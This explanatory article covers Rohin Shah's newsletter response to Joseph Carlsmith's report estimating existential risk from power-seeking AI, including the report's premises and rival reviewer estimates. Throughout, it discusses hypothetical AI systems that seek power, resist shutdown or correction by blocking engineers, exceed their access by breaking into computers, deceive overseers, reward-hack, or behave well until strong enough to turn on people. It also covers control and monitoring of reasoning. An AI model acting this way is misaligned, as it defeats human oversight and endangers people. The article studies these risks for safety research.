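# Rohin Shah's Alignment Newsletter response to Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI

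## Carlsmith's six-premise argument and his 5% estimate

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who studied risks from advanced AI at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), released a draft report titled *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?* in April 2021. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%. Rohin Shah, who had given input on earlier stages of the project, summarized and praised the report in December 2021 in his Alignment Newsletter, a regular digest of research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their designers intend. His own estimate was slightly lower, 3% at first and then about 4%.

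Carlsmith follows the philosopher Toby Ord in defining an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential. This includes both extinction and a future in which people survive but permanently lose any say over what happens to them. Most of Carlsmith's argument concerns the second.

The report came out of Worldview Investigations, an Open Philanthropy project whose staff tried to write down and test the beliefs behind the organization's choice of causes. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), Carlsmith recalled that the goal was to let a thoughtful outsider who didn't trust the staff understand their views on AI, and either come to agree or point out the mistake. That helps explain why the report numbers its premises and gives each a probability, so that a critic can object to one in particular. In the forum post that announced the report,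 *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*, Carlsmith called his views rough and unstable and said that they were not Open Philanthropy's institutional position.

Carlsmith picked 2070 because he and many of his readers could expect to be alive then to find out whether he was right. A different year would change his probabilities but not his reasoning.

### Why a planning system might seek power

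Money, computing power, influence over people and the ability to keep running all widen the range of outcomes an AI system can bring about. A system that chooses its actions by predicting where they will lead, and is capable enough to notice this, has a reason to acquire these things and to resist anyone who would take them away, for almost any objective it might have. Researchers call this instrumental convergence because very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones.

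Carlsmith cites a small precedent, an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders earned reward only for staying out of sight, and the seekers only for spotting them. Both teams still learned to take control of the blocks and ramps. The hiders learned to lock up even ramps that were of no direct use to them, because seekers could use the ramps to get past their walls. This is weak evidence about the real world, because the environment was a toy, it's unclear how much planning the agents did, and nobody was trying to train them not to take control of objects. But it does show that agents can learn to control resources without being directly rewarded for it.

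Carlsmith considers this danger distinctive because a capable system with bad objectives would actively work against the people trying to fix it. A crashed plane stays where it fell, and nuclear contamination doesn't try to spread, even when it is hard to clean up.

One objection is that many intelligent humans show no great desire for power. Carlsmith answers that this owes a lot to their circumstances. Most people don't try to found a billion-dollar company because the odds are poor and the effort is enormous, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar check. He grants that instrumental convergence is an empirical claim and could be false. Training might produce systems that never consider plans for seizing power, even when such plans would serve their objectives. He thinks that would be delicate to achieve, and he also lists this part of the argument among those where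 his abstractions are most likely to mislead.

### The terms

The argument is about a particular kind of machine, which Carlsmith calls an APS system, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. It has three properties:

- *Advanced capability.* It outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, military or business strategy, engineering, hacking or persuasion.
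- *Agentic planning.* It makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. A program that plays chess by looking ahead can meet this test. A thermostat can't.
- *Strategic awareness.* Its model of the world is good enough to represent what would follow from gaining or losing power over people and the physical environment. DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo falls short here, because its model covers a Go board and nothing else.

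Carlsmith uses the example of an automated chief executive to show that a combination of components can have agentic planning and strategic awareness even if no single component is an agent. One component forecasts earnings, another drafts plans, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth splits the plan into tasks. If the combined system also beats the best human executives at strategy, it is an APS system.

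Carlsmith defines misaligned behavior as unintended behavior caused by a problem with an AI system's objectives rather than a lack of skill. His March 2022 talk, *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, illustrates the difference with two employees. One gives a bad presentation, which is incompetence, and the other cleverly steals the company's money, which is misalignment.

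Some misalignment doesn't involve power. The report describes an AI system that runs an electrical grid for two towns but, because of an odd flaw in its objectives, sends electricity only to town A during certain storms. This harms town B but doesn't threaten the species. If the system would also break into outside computers during those storms to improve its calculations, or block the engineers who try to take it offline, it would be *PS-misaligned* (PS for power-seeking). This means that there are inputs on which it would seek power in unintended ways because of problems with its objectives. The system is PS-misaligned even in fine weather, when it behaves perfectly, because it would still seek power in those storms.

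The system is *practically PS-misaligned* if a storm of the relevant kind arrives while it is in use, and otherwise it is practically PS-aligned despite its flaw. Operators can therefore make a flawed system safe in practice for as long as they can control what it encounters. Practical PS-alignment is a much lower standard than behaving well in every physically possible situation. The difference matters for the numbers below, because Carlsmith thinks the higher standard would be very hard to meet and is far less sure about the lower one.

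### The six premises

With those terms in hand, the argument runs as follows. By 2070:

1. **Timelines.** It will become possible, and affordable, to build APS systems.
2. **Incentives.** There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. **Alignment difficulty.** It will be much harder to build APS systems that would be practically PS-aligned than to build ones that would be practically PS-misaligned but still look attractive enough to deploy.
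4. **High-impact failures.** Some deployed APS systems will meet inputs on which they seek power in unintended ways, and the damage will add up to more than $1 trillion in 2021 dollars.
5. **Disempowerment.** Some of this power-seeking will grow, taken together, until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. **Catastrophe.** That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

A few of the premises are easy to misread. Premise 2 uses "incentives" broadly. If customers want tables and flammable wood is the cheapest material, Carlsmith counts that as an incentive to make flammable tables, even though nobody wants the flammability. Similarly, there could be strong incentives to build planning, strategically aware systems simply because the available training methods produce them. Premise 3 is a comparison, so it could be false even if alignment is hard, provided that the unsafe systems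 were visibly unsafe and so nobody wanted to deploy them. The trillion dollars of damage in premise 4, roughly six Hurricane Katrinas by Carlsmith's reckoning, falls far short of ending human control, so he makes disempowerment a separate step.

Premise 5 would hold if many AI systems each had a limited share of power and humans ended up with almost none. It doesn't require a single system to take over the world.

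Each premise is conditional on the ones before it. Carlsmith's 65% for high-impact failures assumes that APS systems are feasible, that the incentives are strong, and that aligned systems are harder to build than misaligned ones. His probability that all four hold is much lower. By the chain rule of probability, the chance that every premise holds is the chance of the first, times the chance of the second given the first, times the chance of the third given the first two, and so on.

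| Premise | Carlsmith's probability in 2021, given the premises above it | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines | 65% | 65% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. High-impact failures | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

So the product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%.

The 65% for timelines is Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress. He draws on other Open Philanthropy research without re-arguing it, and invites readers to substitute their own figure. For a reader who is certain that APS systems will arrive, the final estimate rises to 7.9%. He puts incentives at 80% mostly because planning and strategic awareness would be useful for work people want done, like running companies or research programs. His main doubt is that collections of specialized systems might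 do the same work without together amounting to an APS system, and he is wary of his own intuition that a given task "obviously" needs a given ability. He says he hasn't thought very much about the 95% for catastrophe. That premise could fail, for example, if the AI systems that displaced humanity created a good future of their own accord.

The three middle premises in the table, alignment difficulty, high-impact failures and disempowerment, together reduce the probability tenfold. Timelines and incentives together only halve it, and the catastrophe premise barely changes it. Carlsmith's numbers for the middle three depend on how well people could prevent or correct misaligned power-seeking, and Shah was more hopeful about that.

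### How firmly he held the number

Carlsmith regards 5% as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, since a catastrophe of this kind could happen even if one of the premises were false. Someone might build a dangerous APS system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. A developer might deploy one by accident. Systems that don't meet the APS definition might seek power anyway. To cover such cases he would add "a percentage point or two", an adjustment he describes as especially unprincipled. In the comments under *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*, he said more loosely that he didn't see such scenarios making up more than about half of the risk. Neither figure includes catastrophes that don't center on misaligned power-seeking, such as AI that faithfully serves a would-be dictator.

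Carlsmith's estimate is highly uncertain. In a footnote, he reports that his central estimate varied between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations were on his mind that day. When he tried low-end and high-end values for all the premises, the product ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%. He took this as a reason not to rely on the number, and remarked that one might worry more about the upper end. He still preferred giving a figure to writing "significant risk", because people can disagree with a figure more precisely.

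Carlsmith had two broader doubts about his own judgment. The whole scenario struck him as "a very specific way things could go," and he had a background sense that visions of the future like this usually turn out wrong. He and the people he talked to most about AI were also heavily selected for being worried about it. He tried to allow for both and conceded that it was difficult.

Carlsmith also checked the result using fewer premises, partly in response to a known complaint that multiplying many premises makes an estimate too low. A three-premise version, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, gives 4.6%, which he also rounds to 5%. This isn't much of an independent test, and he didn't present it as one, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises and tried to keep his probabilities consistent across the versions.

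### The later figures

In May 2022, five months after Shah's summary, Carlsmith added a note to the draft saying that his estimate had risen to above 10%. He left the six original numbers in place, so the calculation below the note still ends at 5%. Shorter timelines are unlikely to explain the whole increase. With timelines and incentives both set to 100%, the other four numbers multiply to only 9.9%. Adding the percentage point or two for outside scenarios would bring the total above 10%, but only with complete certainty on those two premises, so he had probably also grown more pessimistic about at least one of the other four.

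Carlsmith later cut the report to less than half its length for *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), an Oxford University Press volume edited by Jacob Barrett, Hilary Greaves and David Thorstad. In the conclusion, which he quoted when he announced the shorter version, he estimates a "greater than 10%" chance that AI systems will permanently disempower the human species within his lifetime, rather than by 2070.

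By November 2025, Carlsmith was leaving Open Philanthropy for the AI company Anthropic, to help design the character of its Claude models. In the post explaining the move, he wrote that the technology such companies are building has a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's entire future. He gave no date for that figure and didn't restrict it to power-seeking, so it can't be compared directly with his 2021 estimate of 5%.

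## What Shah wrote, and where he differed

*Analyzing the argument for risk from power-seeking AI*, issue 170 of the Alignment Newsletter, came out on December 8, 2021. Items in the newsletter summarize someone else's work and often add a separately labeled opinion, so readers can tell Shah's account of Carlsmith's reasoning from his judgment of it. His opinion of the report is three sentences long.

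Shah was one of some twenty people whom Carlsmith thanks for earlier input, a few of them far more pessimistic than either man.

The summary opens with a quick version of the argument, in which people try to avert the catastrophe but "will probably fail". Carlsmith's estimates imply only about a 10% chance of catastrophe even if the first two premises hold. Shah was restating the classic case for AI risk, and he reports Carlsmith's 5% estimate further down, but a reader who stopped after the first paragraph would think Carlsmith considered catastrophe more likely than he did.

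### The seven remedies

Much of the summary is about why people might fail to fix a problem they can see coming. Shah lists seven remedies that Carlsmith considers, each with its obstacles:

- *Give the system the right objectives.* Developers would need a training goal that captures what they want (outer alignment). They would also need the trained system to pursue that goal, and not something that merely went along with it during training (inner alignment). It wasn't clear how to do either.
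- *Shape its objectives to be less dangerous.* A myopic system, one that cares only about the near future, would have little use for power it could only use next year. But researchers didn't know how to produce myopia, and there are strong incentives against it, since much valuable work requires planning ahead.
- *Limit its capabilities.* Developers could build specialists instead of general-purpose systems. There are strong incentives for generality, though, and some specialists would be dangerous too.
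- *Prevent it from improving itself.* Developers would have to anticipate every way a system could become more capable, and they have reasons to want systems that learn from experience.
- *Control the situations it meets.* This is like taking the flawed electrical-grid system offline before every storm. It gets harder as capabilities increase, because a more capable system has more options in any situation.
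- *Set a high bar for safety before deployment.* A system might seek power during training, before it reaches the bar. Many incentives also favor faster and riskier deployment, even after *warning shots*, serious but recoverable failures that alert people to a larger danger.
- *Correct it, or limit the damage, after deployment.* People would seem to need at least as much power as the misaligned systems. A correction that works at one level of capability might also fail at the next.

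Another item in the same issue of the Alignment Newsletter illustrates how hard it can be to choose the right objective. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* reports experiments in which researchers built four simulated environments and gave agents nine imperfect substitutes for the true goal. They then made the agents stronger, for instance by enlarging their neural networks. In five of the nine cases, the agents scored well on the substitute at the expense of the true goal, which researchers call reward hacking. In four cases, this behavior increased drastically after the agents became only moderately stronger. The contributor who summarized the paper thought the substitutes were obviously wrong. Shah agreed that future substitutes would probably be less clearly wrong, but he pointed out that one of the paper's substitutes, maximizing average speed in a driving simulation, had been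 the default setting. The researchers noticed the problem only after they had trained large networks on it.

A remedy can face an obstacle and still work, and developers can combine several remedies. In the comments under *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*, Carlsmith wrote that whether a system is safe in practice depends on how its capabilities, objectives and circumstances interact. Partial success with each could be enough. So two people can accept everything on Shah's list and still disagree about how likely the remedies are to work.

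### From 3% to 4%

Shah called the report "a great investigation of the typical argument for existential risk" from AI systems that optimize against humans. He assigned his own probabilities to the premises without looking at Carlsmith's and got a 3% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070. He then decided his number for premise 4, high-impact failures, was probably too low, and said he would now get "something more like 4%". He didn't explain what changed his mind. He wrote that he differed from Carlsmith, who got 5%, mainly in being more optimistic about possible remedies, but that the differences were "tiny relative to our high overall uncertainty".

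Because Shah didn't look at Carlsmith's numbers first, the closeness of the two results means more than it would if he had started from 5% and adjusted. But the estimates aren't fully independent, because Shah used the same six premises, and how someone divides up an argument can influence the total. Like Carlsmith's 5%, both of Shah's figures leave out scenarios in which one of the premises is false.

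Shah didn't include his six probabilities in the issue, and he wasn't among the several reviewers of Carlsmith's report who gave a figure for each premise. Any claim that he disagreed about one premise in particular is therefore an inference. His explanation doesn't settle the question, because the remedies in it bear on several premises. Better ways to give systems the right objectives would make alignment easier (premise 3). Strict standards for deployment, or careful control of the situations a system encounters, could prevent trillion-dollar failures (premise 4). Correction could keep a failure from growing into disempowerment (premise 5).

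Some arithmetic shows how little disagreement is needed. Suppose Shah shared all of Carlsmith's numbers except the one for alignment difficulty. The other five multiply to about 0.128, so a total of 4% requires 0.04 ÷ 0.128, or about 31%, where Carlsmith has 40%. The same calculation works for the other two premises:

| The only premise changed | Carlsmith's figure | Figure that gives 4% | Figure that gives 3% |
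|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Alignment difficulty | 40% | 31% | 23% |
| 4. High-impact failures | 65% | 51% | 38% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 31% | 23% |

Shah did not give any of the figures in the last two columns. If he was a little more optimistic about all three premises, the gaps would be even smaller, because 37%, 60% and 37% also give a total of 4%.

Going from 3% to 4% by changing only premise 4 means raising that premise's probability by about a third, for example from 38% to 51%. Shah's figures are round, so the real change could have been much smaller or larger. The calculation also assumes that he did not change premise 5. Someone who raises premise 4 because they now expect more failures that do barely over a trillion dollars of damage should lower premise 5 somewhat, since those failures are less likely to end in disempowerment.

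Shah and Carlsmith could also have disagreed more than their totals suggest. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, an interview from August 2019, Shah very tentatively gave about a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities, within two decades. AGI isn't the same as an APS system, and he may have changed his mind by 2021, but someone with that view might well give premise 1 more than Carlsmith's 65%. If Shah had given it 80%, for example, and agreed with Carlsmith on everything else except alignment difficulty, he would have needed to give alignment difficulty about 25% to reach a total of 4%.

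### The reasons he had given in 2019

The same interview gives the fullest account of why Shah was optimistic before he read Carlsmith's report. He was then a doctoral student at UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, and AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, was interviewing people who thought AI might be safe by default. When asked how likely things were to go well without additional safety research by people like those in the room, he said 80 to 90%, then settled on 90%, though he said it felt far too confident.

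His main reason was that he expected AI to improve gradually. AI systems would then have survivable failures before unsurvivable ones, and researchers would respond by fixing the underlying problem instead of patching the symptom and redeploying. He gave the precedent of fairness, where a great deal of research followed after someone noticed that AI systems treated people unfairly. He also expected developers to be careful, because extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else.

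This optimism depended heavily on gradual progress. Shah said that if AI went from below human level to vastly above it within a week, he would put the chance of doom at perhaps 70% or more. He endorsed that number even less than his others because he found such a world hard to picture.

Shah thought that AI could hardly cause extinction without deceiving people, and he would be very surprised if nobody had caught a system deceiving people earlier, when the stakes were lower. In an exchange posted under Bergal's *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism* (2019), another researcher agreed that people would notice deception early but doubted that they would know whether they had fixed it. The researcher added that only one leader of a large team would have to get this wrong and deploy the system. Shah replied that such people answer to shareholders, governments and public opinion, and that societies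 tend to avoid risk, but he conceded that this didn't rule the scenario out. Both expected warning signs, so they disagreed more about how well people would use those signs to correct problems than about alignment.

Shah called two further reasons "sketchier". He expected AI systems to become easier to understand as they grew more capable, because they would rely on concepts that people also use, such as objects, causes and deception. He also doubted that future systems would consist of an objective plus an all-purpose intelligence that pursues it. Systems at the time looked to him more like collections of learned rules of thumb. He thought this weakened the standard arguments for danger without showing that AI would be safe. The other researcher answered that jumbled goals might be harder to inspect or replace.

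Shah was answering different questions when he put the risk at 10% in 2019 and at 3% or 4% in 2021, so the lower number doesn't show that he had become more optimistic. The 2019 estimate, which he gave as a 90% chance of avoiding the danger, had no deadline. It assumed that the specialized field of AI safety disappeared, leaving only its existing work and AI researchers who were conscientious anyway. The 2021 estimate stopped at 2070, followed Carlsmith's premises, and allowed for whatever safety work people would actually do. In the comments under Bergal's post, Shah said that he might have answered 80% or 95% instead of 90% at another time of day, and that the 2019 figure covered only AI systems whose goals conflict with those of humans.

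### His views at Google DeepMind

Shah later joined DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, where he leads work on AGI safety and alignment. The introduction to *Rohin Shah on DeepMind*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview hosted by Rob Wiblin, placed him between "doomers" and "doubters". It described him as troubled by ways things could go wrong, but not convinced that there are very strong reasons to expect a terrible outcome.

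He was also lead author of Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), in which he and his colleagues proposed two lines of defense against misalignment. Developers first try to train a model with the right aims, partly by using AI to help people judge its work. They then monitor the model and restrict its access, to limit the harm if the training fails. This approach combines several of the remedies from issue 170 and doesn't rely on the first alone.

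Shah returned to Carlsmith's argument in a second interview, which Wiblin recorded in December 2025 and 80,000 Hours published in June 2026. Wiblin described the argument as a worry that developers will accidentally teach AI systems, through inaccurate feedback, to deceive them, which is narrower than the argument in the report. Shah agreed that this could easily happen and was perhaps even likely. But he said developers would reward systems for what they achieve over a week or a month at most. He thought the natural prediction was a system that cheats to get a high score within that time, whereas taking over the world would require much longer-term goals. He couldn't rule out that short-term deception would develop into something more ambitious, but he didn't expect it by default.

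In effect, Shah suggested that ordinary training might produce some of the myopia that his 2021 summary had described as hard to create. His reply depends on its assumption about training, and the incentives against myopia that he listed in 2021 are also incentives to train systems on longer tasks.

Shah's original worry was the difficulty of overseeing systems whose reasoning people can't follow. Current systems hadn't reached that point, so he didn't base his optimism on how well they behaved. He still expected many problems to show up early enough to work on. But he allowed that a system might behave well until it was powerful enough to turn on people successfully, and said safety techniques have to hold up against that strategy. In 2019 he had said he couldn't really imagine what would convince him that an AI system would turn on people without having tried to deceive them first.

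Shah's views on the high bar before deployment had become more specific. He thought the field put too much emphasis on testing every model before release, because launch schedules push companies to make the tests quick. He argued that capabilities grow smoothly enough for a company to test an earlier model and leave a margin of safety. He made an exception for a model's inclinations, which small changes in training can shift considerably from one version to the next. That exception matters because the argument about power-seeking concerns what a system would try to do as well as what it can do. For misalignment, he was also more concerned about models used inside the company, where they have more permissions, and a test before public release comes too late to cover that use.

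According to Wiblin's summary of the interview, Shah considers catastrophic misalignment "plausible but unlikely". He expects that in the medium term Google DeepMind will rely mainly on control to argue that its Gemini models are safe. Control means monitoring and restricting a model so that it can't do serious harm even if it is misaligned.

He had also become less confident that AI companies would act on every good idea. He said they do care about safety, but a change that makes a model safer can unexpectedly make it worse in other ways, so they can adopt only a few safety measures at a time. He advised outsiders to think of the companies as apathetic rather than hostile, and wanted outside experts to audit them. He expected AI to speed up alignment research about as much as other AI research, but he was much less sure that governments would keep pace.

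Part of the monitoring Shah favors relies on models writing out their reasoning before they answer, so that people or other programs can check it for signs of scheming. In an interview with Wiblin, he gave a median estimate that this would keep working for another four or five years, longer than many of his colleagues expected. In September 2026 he and Anca Dragan, also of Google DeepMind, argued for protecting it in *The case for reasoning transparency*, an essay for the company's new DeepMind Institute. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), reported that they saw a worrying decline in the transparency of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They thought developers could keep building more capable models if they designed the models' reasoning to stay readable, but that competition might weaken the incentive to do so, and that regulation could help.

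## Rival estimates and the dispute over multiplying premises

Shah's 4% estimate falls near the middle of a wide range. Open Philanthropy asked outside readers to review Carlsmith's report. On December 16, 2021, eight days after Shah's summary appeared, Carlsmith posted the reviews whose writers had agreed to publication, and he added two more over the next two years. Of the twelve reviewers whose comments are now public, five put the risk above 4% and seven put it below. The highest estimate is more than three million times the lowest.

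Open Philanthropy asked reviewers, in a form titled *Alignment report reviewer questions*, for rough probabilities on claims it admitted were imprecise, and said it wanted only "a loose sense" of where each person stood. The table below gives estimates from five reviewers: Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress; Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster; Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher; Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance; and David Thorstad, the philosopher who later co-edited the volume containing Carlsmith's shortened report. The last row gives the medians of 21 superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, surveyed them with funding from Open Philanthropy. They first worked alone, then questioned one another's views, and made their final updates in May 2023.

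| | 1. Timelines | 2. Incentives | 3. Alignment difficulty | 4. High-impact failures | 5. Disempowerment | 6. Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
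| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Superforecasters | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |

Thorstad's total is tiny almost entirely because of his low estimates for two premises, alignment difficulty and disempowerment. With Carlsmith's 40% for both, his total would have been about 0.7%. He doubted that any disempowerment would be permanent and wanted a positive argument for instrumental convergence. Garfinkel was skeptical of instrumental convergence as Carlsmith stated it, and thought developers might find it easy in practice to select for systems that don't seek power.

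People can also reach the same overall estimate for opposite reasons. The philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous software engineer both ended up at 2%. Wallace gave a 10% chance of APS systems being feasible by 2070 and a 95% chance of high-impact failures if the earlier premises held. The engineer gave 90% and 10% for the same two premises.

The superforecasters thought alignment was harder than Carlsmith did, but expected people to prevent or contain the damage anyway. Their medians multiply to about 42% for the first three premises, twice his 21%, and to 0.5% for the last three, compared with his 25%. Good Judgment also asked them how likely out-of-control AGI was to cause a catastrophe by 2200 if AGI arrives by 2070, and they gave 6%.

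Carlsmith lowered his estimate only somewhat in response to the forecasters. He didn't find their written arguments very persuasive, and he wasn't sure how far to trust good short-range forecasters on a question about 2070. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was. He saw less reason to defer to forecasters on the last premise, which they put at 40%, because he considered whether permanent disempowerment would be a catastrophe to be largely an ethical question.

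### Soares's 77%

The most pessimistic reviewer was Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose staff have long considered AI catastrophe likely. He praised the report as clear and well reasoned and thought its answer was much too low. Instead of the six premises he used the three-premise version from Carlsmith's appendix:

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares |
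|---|---|---|
| APS systems become possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 85% |
| Aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 35% | 95% |
| Deployed misaligned systems cause an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% |
| Product | 4.6% | 77% |

Soares thought 77% was probably a bit low too. He attributed most of the remaining chance of survival to the possibility that AI would take longer than he expected.

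Soares had short timelines partly because of AI's recent progress. Fifteen years earlier, people had pointed to specific things AI couldn't do, such as recognizing images, playing Go or writing simple programs. AI could now do nearly all of them, and when he pressed people for the next obstacles, they became vague. He also suspected that AI had come further since 1970 than it still had to go. Carlsmith replied that AI might be like brain emulation, where fifty years of impressive neuroscience may have covered less than half the distance. He also thought AI systems still couldn't do a huge amount of human work. The superforecasters' 80% in 2023 is closer to Soares's figure than to Carlsmith's.

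Timelines explain little of the gap between the two men's estimates, though. Multiplying Soares's 85% for timelines by Carlsmith's other two figures still gives only 6%. Someone who expects AI sooner might also raise the second number, because there would be less time to solve alignment, but nearly all of the difference comes from what each man expected to happen once the technology exists.

Shah summarized Soares's comments in the same issue of the Alignment Newsletter, directly after Carlsmith's report. He listed three disagreements about AI and one about method. The first was about timelines, where Shah found it hard to derive "more concrete disagreements" because Soares's argument had a very different structure from the report's. The second was Soares's expectation that nobody would solve alignment in time, which Shah also didn't see how to make more concrete. The third was about warning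 shots. The fourth was Soares's complaint that splitting the argument into six claims biases the answer downward. Shah added no opinion of his own, although that complaint applies to his 4% as much as to Carlsmith's 5%.

### Does multiplying make the answer too low?

The complaint is called the multiple-stage fallacy. Multiplying conditional probabilities is mathematically valid, but critics worry that people who want to seem reasonably uncertain tend to put each step around 50%. Six such steps multiply to about 1.6% and three to 12.5%, whatever the subject. Soares pointed out that Carlsmith's 5% lies between those two figures, close to their geometric mean, and feared that the method had produced most of the answer.

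Shared causes make the problem worse. Suppose six steps toward disaster all depend on whether governments and companies respond competently, and a forecaster considers competence and incompetence equally likely. Each step has a 10% chance of happening if the response is competent and a 90% chance if it is incompetent. Each step therefore has a 50% chance on its own, and multiplying six of those gives 1.6%. But the real chance of disaster is about 27%, because an incompetent response makes all six steps likely together. The forecaster can avoid this error by conditioning each step on the earlier ones. If the first step happens, the response is probably incompetent, so the second step has an 82% chance. If the second happens too, the third has an 89% chance. A forecaster who leaves the later estimates near 50% hasn't accounted for the earlier steps.

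Soares's real-life example was an article by the forecaster Nate Silver about the six stages Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, which Trump then won. Soares also quickly assigned his own numbers to all six of Carlsmith's premises and got 69%, eight points below his answer with three. He took the drop as a sign that he had fallen for the fallacy too.

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares's at MIRI, had made the same charge in April 2021 in the comments under *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*. He added that a 5% chance of disaster means a 95% chance of no disaster, which he considered a very confident prediction and no more cautious than the reverse. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, disagreed. He wrote that most events as specific as humans building an AI that permanently disempowers them don't happen, so the probability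 should be low unless there is a special argument for it. He thought the usual argument did depend on several steps that must all hold: people have to be able to build such a system, they have to choose to, and it has to turn on them. But he accepted part of the charge, agreeing that if one underlying cause would bring about several of the steps, a forecaster should estimate that cause directly.

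Carlsmith's main reply was that some claims really are conjunctions, and treating them as single claims hides this. His example was a prediction that you'll be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery, which anyone assessing it should break up. An argument should be divided where it naturally divides, and a factor that drives several steps should become a premise itself. In Silver's case, that factor might have been Trump's ability as a campaigner. For AI, Carlsmith suggested a sudden leap in capabilities or general incompetence in society's response. But he didn't think everything was correlated, since how hard alignment turns out to be, for instance, has no obvious connection with how soon AI arrives.

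In the same discussion, Gregory Lewis, who had used the technique in forecasting, supported Carlsmith's use of it as a practical matter. He said good forecasters often break questions down because people tend to overestimate the chance that something dramatic will follow from a suggestive first event, though he had never used more than about four steps. He also warned of an opposite mistake, in which someone lists many routes to an outcome, finds each one fairly plausible, and concludes that the outcome must be very likely.

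Carlsmith could also point to his three-premise version. He thought three was close to the minimum, since AI has to arrive, alignment has to be a real problem, and people have to fail to solve it. Soares welcomed the shorter version but wanted a further check, in which the forecaster lists everything humanity needs to *survive* and multiplies those probabilities. With illustrative figures of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is 22.5%. Carlsmith answered that this works only if survival requires all of the conditions. If alignment proved easy, people might survive with little time or a mediocre research community.

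Soares won a partial concession. Carlsmith said he had been thinking of revising his figure for disempowerment, because AI systems are more likely to take over in a world where they have already done a trillion dollars of damage. He didn't give a new number, but raising the figure from 40% to 60% would bring his total to 7.7%.

Another possibility is that the premises leave out too much. Even if scenarios outside the premises made up half of the risk, the most Carlsmith thought likely, the total would be only about 10%. But a reviewer's overall estimate doesn't have to equal the product of their premise estimates, and Open Philanthropy's summary of the reviews allowed for that. Kokotajlo's six numbers multiply to about 44%, yet he put the overall risk at 65%. He had raised the multiple-stage worry himself and also argued for giving some weight to the views of pessimists. The superforecasters'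 overall estimate was 1%, while their premises multiplied to 0.2%. That gap may be partly a statistical artifact, because multiplying a group's medians doesn't generally give the median of its members' answers.

Carlsmith predicted that few people would accept his six probabilities and object only to multiplying them. The reviews mostly support this. Lifland's 30% and Nanda's 9% are the products of their own premises, and even Kokotajlo's premises account for most of the difference between Carlsmith's 5% and his 65%. Those who see a fallacy here can reply that the urge to seem moderate had already lowered the probability of each premise. Lifland said something close to this in his review. He thought the six steps led readers to ask whether some particular AI system would take over, when safety requires a situation in which *no* actor deploys a system that could. That is much harder to achieve,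 and may justify probabilities that feel overconfident. Carlsmith agreed that such a situation was necessary and that he could have emphasized it more.

The dispute resurfaced later in a LessWrong thread about working as a moderate in AI safety. One commenter mocked Carlsmith for a multiple-stage estimate that gave only an 80% chance that anyone would even try to build agentic AI. Another corrected this, explaining that the 80% is for *strong incentives* to build APS systems, a much narrower category, and the first commenter accepted the correction. The second commenter still thought the report suffered from the fallacy and was "importantly wrong", partly because AI systems could easily take over without strong incentives to build APS systems in particular, and put the incentives premise at 90 or 95%. Even at 100%, Carlsmith's total would rise only from 5.1% to 6.4%, so his figure for this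 premise can't be the main reason his estimate is low.

### Bensinger's prediction and Shah's offer of a bet

Bensinger's second objection to the 5% was that it was out of line with the field. In 2017 he had estimated that at least 80% of the AI safety researchers at five leading organizations would give more than a 10% chance that unsolved technical safety problems would permanently and drastically reduce the value of the future. He repeated the claim in his April 2021 comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*. Shah replied the same day, asking whether Bensinger still believed it and wanted to bet. Shah thought it had probably been false in 2017 as well.

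The two continued by email, and Bensinger ran a survey that May. Shah commented on the wording of the questions and persuaded him to include Open Philanthropy, along with researchers who work on strategy and forecasting. Bensinger published the answers in *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (2021). He had asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been for each of two reasons:

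- humanity doesn't do enough technical AI safety research (median 20%, mean about 30%);
- AI systems don't do what the people deploying them intended (median 30%, mean about 40%).

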